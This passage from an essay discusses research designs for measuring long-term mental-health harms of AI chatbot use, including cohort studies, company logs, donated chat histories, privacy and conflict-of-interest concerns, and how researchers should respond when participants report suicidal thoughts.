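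Medical records may mislead when AI use affects whether people see a doctor. Someone who talks to a chatbot about her depression every night may put off seeing one. If many heavy users did this, they would have fewer diagnoses than equally depressed light users, and AI would appear to protect them. If assistants instead often advised people to get help, heavy users would have more diagnoses without being more ill. This problem affects hospital admissions and deaths less than diagnoses of mild depression.

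The Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning organisation, suggests UK Biobank as a model. Half a million people have agreed to let UK Biobank follow their health, and approved researchers anywhere can use the data. At the invented rates used earlier (one severe event a year per 1,000 people, doubled among the tenth who are exposed), a cohort of that size would have about 550 events a year, over four times the number needed to detect the doubling. UK Biobank's members are now all over 55, so a study of AI companions would need to recruit younger people.

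**Company logs** can follow a very large number of people without asking them anything. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed 812,650 conversations that 11,905 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The logs did not mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers excluded anyone active in the first three months and treated the rest as new users. This is an easy way to approximate the new-user design, but it would count someone who had used ChatGPT for a year as a new user.

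The logs contain no loneliness scores. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses having a language model estimate a person's psychological state from what they write, but warns that such estimates can only be weak approximations that depend on the context. If Nora stopped confiding in the assistant because she had lost hope that it would help, her messages might become more cheerful. If she stopped writing altogether, the log could not show whether she had found a new flatmate, switched to Claude or gone into hospital. Researchers could check the estimates against the questionnaires of people who still answer, but they would need the estimates for people who have stopped answering.

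Researchers can collect **donated chats** without relying on a company's goodwill. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then gave them to the researchers and answered a survey. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 2.6 for 300 heavy users in WildChat, a public collection of chats, so public logs are a poor substitute for donated ones.

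Participants have to donate their chat histories themselves, so donation doesn't help with those who have stopped answering. It does help with people who skip waves. If Nora returned after a year, her history could show what she had talked about in the meantime, though not how she had felt.

The people who donate their chat histories are also unusual. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which used histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, describes its donors as a convenience sample of paid workers who were willing to share their histories. Teenagers may be especially reluctant to do so. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 American middle-school pupils and found that over half used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers". A study that requires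 both a parent's signature and the child's chats will probably miss many of these pupils.

### Adding questions to a cohort that already exists

ABCD has several years of mental health data from before ChatGPT, which researchers can't collect from a new cohort of AI users. Its members were roughly 13 to 16 when ChatGPT came out. Researchers could check whether those who now confide in AI were already more depressed at 11, and adjust for it if they were.

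The ABCD Study already measures technology use in some detail. Its *ABCD Youth Protocol Summary* (2023) lists software that recorded phone and app use at the five-year follow-up, and its data guide, *Novel Technologies*, includes the phone records and a long screen-time questionnaire. None of these measures is specific to AI. App records might show that someone had opened ChatGPT, but not why, and they would miss use on a laptop. Adding a few questions about why participants use AI would therefore help a lot.

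*Prospective Associations Between Early Adolescent Problematic Screen Use, Mental Health, Sleep* (2026), an earlier ABCD analysis, shows that such questions can produce results quickly. It covered 8,119 children aged 11 to 12. Those who reported more addiction-like use of phones or social media had more depressive symptoms, suicidal behaviour and sleep disturbance a year later. The researchers adjusted for confounders measured at the start, but the analysis compares different children, so lasting differences between them could still explain part of the result.

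If a tenth of ABCD's roughly 11,300 remaining members talked to AI for company, the study would be large enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness, but too small to detect a doubling of rare severe events. Birth cohorts could extend the evidence to other ages. Members of the Dunedin Study, for instance, are in their fifties and have given researchers information about themselves since childhood, though the cohort is so small that few are likely to have an AI companion.

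The people who run these cohorts have good reason to be careful about adding questions. Each one lengthens a questionnaire that participants already find long, and a question about ChatGPT may be out of date in five years. Questions about what people use AI for, and whether they have tried to cut down, should stay relevant longer than questions about particular products.

### Two current initiatives

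The OpenAI Foundation is supporting the Child Mind Institute, an American non-profit, in building tools to study young people's mental health while they use chatbots. The institute's *New project will develop tools to study youth mental health* describes combining clinical assessments, digital journals and behavioural measures with chat histories stripped of identifying details. Few studies have had both conversations and a clinician's assessment of the same people. Having both could show which patterns in a chat accompany real distress.

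The project will initially last one year, and its stated aim is to find useful signals and begin scaling them up. A study of slow harms would need to follow the same young people for much longer, so this project is preparation for one. The announcement gives no sample size and does not commit the institute to a longer follow-up.

The second initiative is the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, a group of psychologists and campaigners. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group that supports the coalition, announced its launch in February. The coalition invited adults to spend 10 to 15 minutes anonymously describing changes they had noticed in themselves or someone they knew after long use of AI. This may reveal harms that nobody has thought of, but researchers can't follow anonymous contributors over time, and unaffected people have no reason to respond.

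The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) reports on its meeting at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October. According to SmarterArticles, attendees agreed on seven urgent research areas, including dependency and social relationships, and planned shared research infrastructure and a regularly updated literature review. The plan as reported does not include a cohort study. Shared infrastructure could lead to one, and would be most useful if it began with a common set of questions, so that research groups could compare results.

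### What AI companies could be asked to provide

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) proposes that AI companies state what their safety evidence covers, including who was studied, for how long and with which version of the system. A company might have to write, "We studied 981 adults for 28 days and have no evidence about longer use." For products meant for companionship or regular personal advice, Li and colleagues want evidence on sustained use in proportion to that role.

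Stating the follow-up period takes almost no effort and would keep readers from mistaking a four-week result for a general assurance. It would not by itself lead to longer studies, since a company could truthfully report a 28-day follow-up every year.

Li and colleagues also want independent researchers to have access to evidence about repeated use, under rules that protect users. According to Harvard Medicine, the psychiatrist John Torous urged Congress to fund long-term studies and said that companies need incentives to share information securely. SmarterArticles reports that experts at a World Health Organization workshop recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.

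One serious objection concerns privacy. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on donated histories covering several years, warns that the combination of events in someone's life can identify them even without their name, and the researchers will not release the text. The Child Mind Institute says it will share all its data, which will be hard to do while protecting the young people whose chats it holds. The ABCD Study's *Data Sharing* reports that the study's shared data had been misused and misrepresented, although nobody's identity was exposed, and that the study contacted every participant about it.

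Removing every link between donors and their histories protects privacy, but researchers can then no longer tell whose history is whose. The consent form described in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) therefore stated that the researchers could not delete histories on request. For the same reason, nobody could match a second wave of data to the first. Researchers running a cohort study have to keep the link and protect it.

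The Center for Humane Technology suggests learning from Sentinel, the American system for monitoring drug safety. Hospitals and insurers keep their data, and researchers send them questions and receive only the answers. This would protect AI users' conversations well. But an insurer's records can show both that a patient took a drug and that she later fell ill, whereas a ChatGPT user's conversations are held by OpenAI and her diagnosis by a hospital. Somebody would have to link the two, with the user's consent, before researchers could learn much about harm from a system like Sentinel.

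**Company influence** is harder to deal with. In written answers to the US Senate, Prinstein (2025) argued that research which technology companies both fund and control has an inherent conflict of interest, and that the law should require access for independent researchers. The Center for Humane Technology adds that researchers who rely on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and can't be sure the data they receive are complete. The Center is not neutral either, because it advised the legal team of a family whose son died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT.

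The Child Mind Institute says that it alone is developing and carrying out its project. Funding is less of a problem when the funder doesn't control the research, but the need to renew a grant after a year can still influence what researchers choose to study. Publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data would help, as would giving outside researchers supervised access to check the results.

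Li and colleagues answer objections about cost and delay by saying that the evidence should match the product, so a tool for a single task would need much less than a permanent personal adviser. A cohort's cost is modest by industry standards. Paying 10,000 people $10 for each of 15 questionnaires over five years would cost $1.5 million, and staff would cost more. Delay would be a strong objection if companies had to finish a three-year study before each release, because the model would be obsolete by then. The objection is much weaker if the study begins when the product does and the company can change the product as results come in.

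### When a questionnaire reveals a crisis

Some participants will tell researchers that they are thinking about suicide. Before the first wave, researchers need to decide who will read such answers, how soon, and what that person will do. They should also tell participants how soon answers will be read, so that nobody wrongly assumes someone is monitoring them at night or over the weekend. A reasonable minimum is to show these participants crisis contacts at once and have a trained person call them within a day.

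If researchers called everyone who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, they might have to call some 2,600 people after every wave in a cohort of 10,000 with scores like those in the American survey of AI use and depression. The questionnaire's ninth item, about thoughts of death or self-harm, is a better trigger for an urgent call, while people with high total scores could receive information about where to get help.

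Helping participants changes the difference a study measures. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 heavy users and 20 of 1,000 light users report suicidal thoughts at the second wave, and that without help all 60 would still have them at the third. The researchers call all 60, and half of those in each group recover. At the third wave, 20 heavy users and 10 light users still have suicidal thoughts, so the difference between the groups falls from two percentage points to one.

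Researchers should not withhold the call to protect an estimate. They can count the people they call as cases at the second wave, since those answers came before any help, and record every call and referral. From then on, these participants' scores reflect the combined effect of AI use and help. A harder problem is that participants may learn which answers trigger a call. Someone who doesn't want one may mark "not at all" next time or stop answering, and either would hide a harm.

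Researchers who collect chat histories have the same duty but less chance of fulfilling it. A donated history may reveal a crisis from eight months earlier, and researchers who have destroyed the link to the donor can't contact anyone. If they keep the link, they can at least find out whether the person is safe, but they need to have asked permission to get in touch. With a teenager, they also need to have agreed in advance when they will tell a parent, because the chats may contain what the teenager was keeping from their parents.
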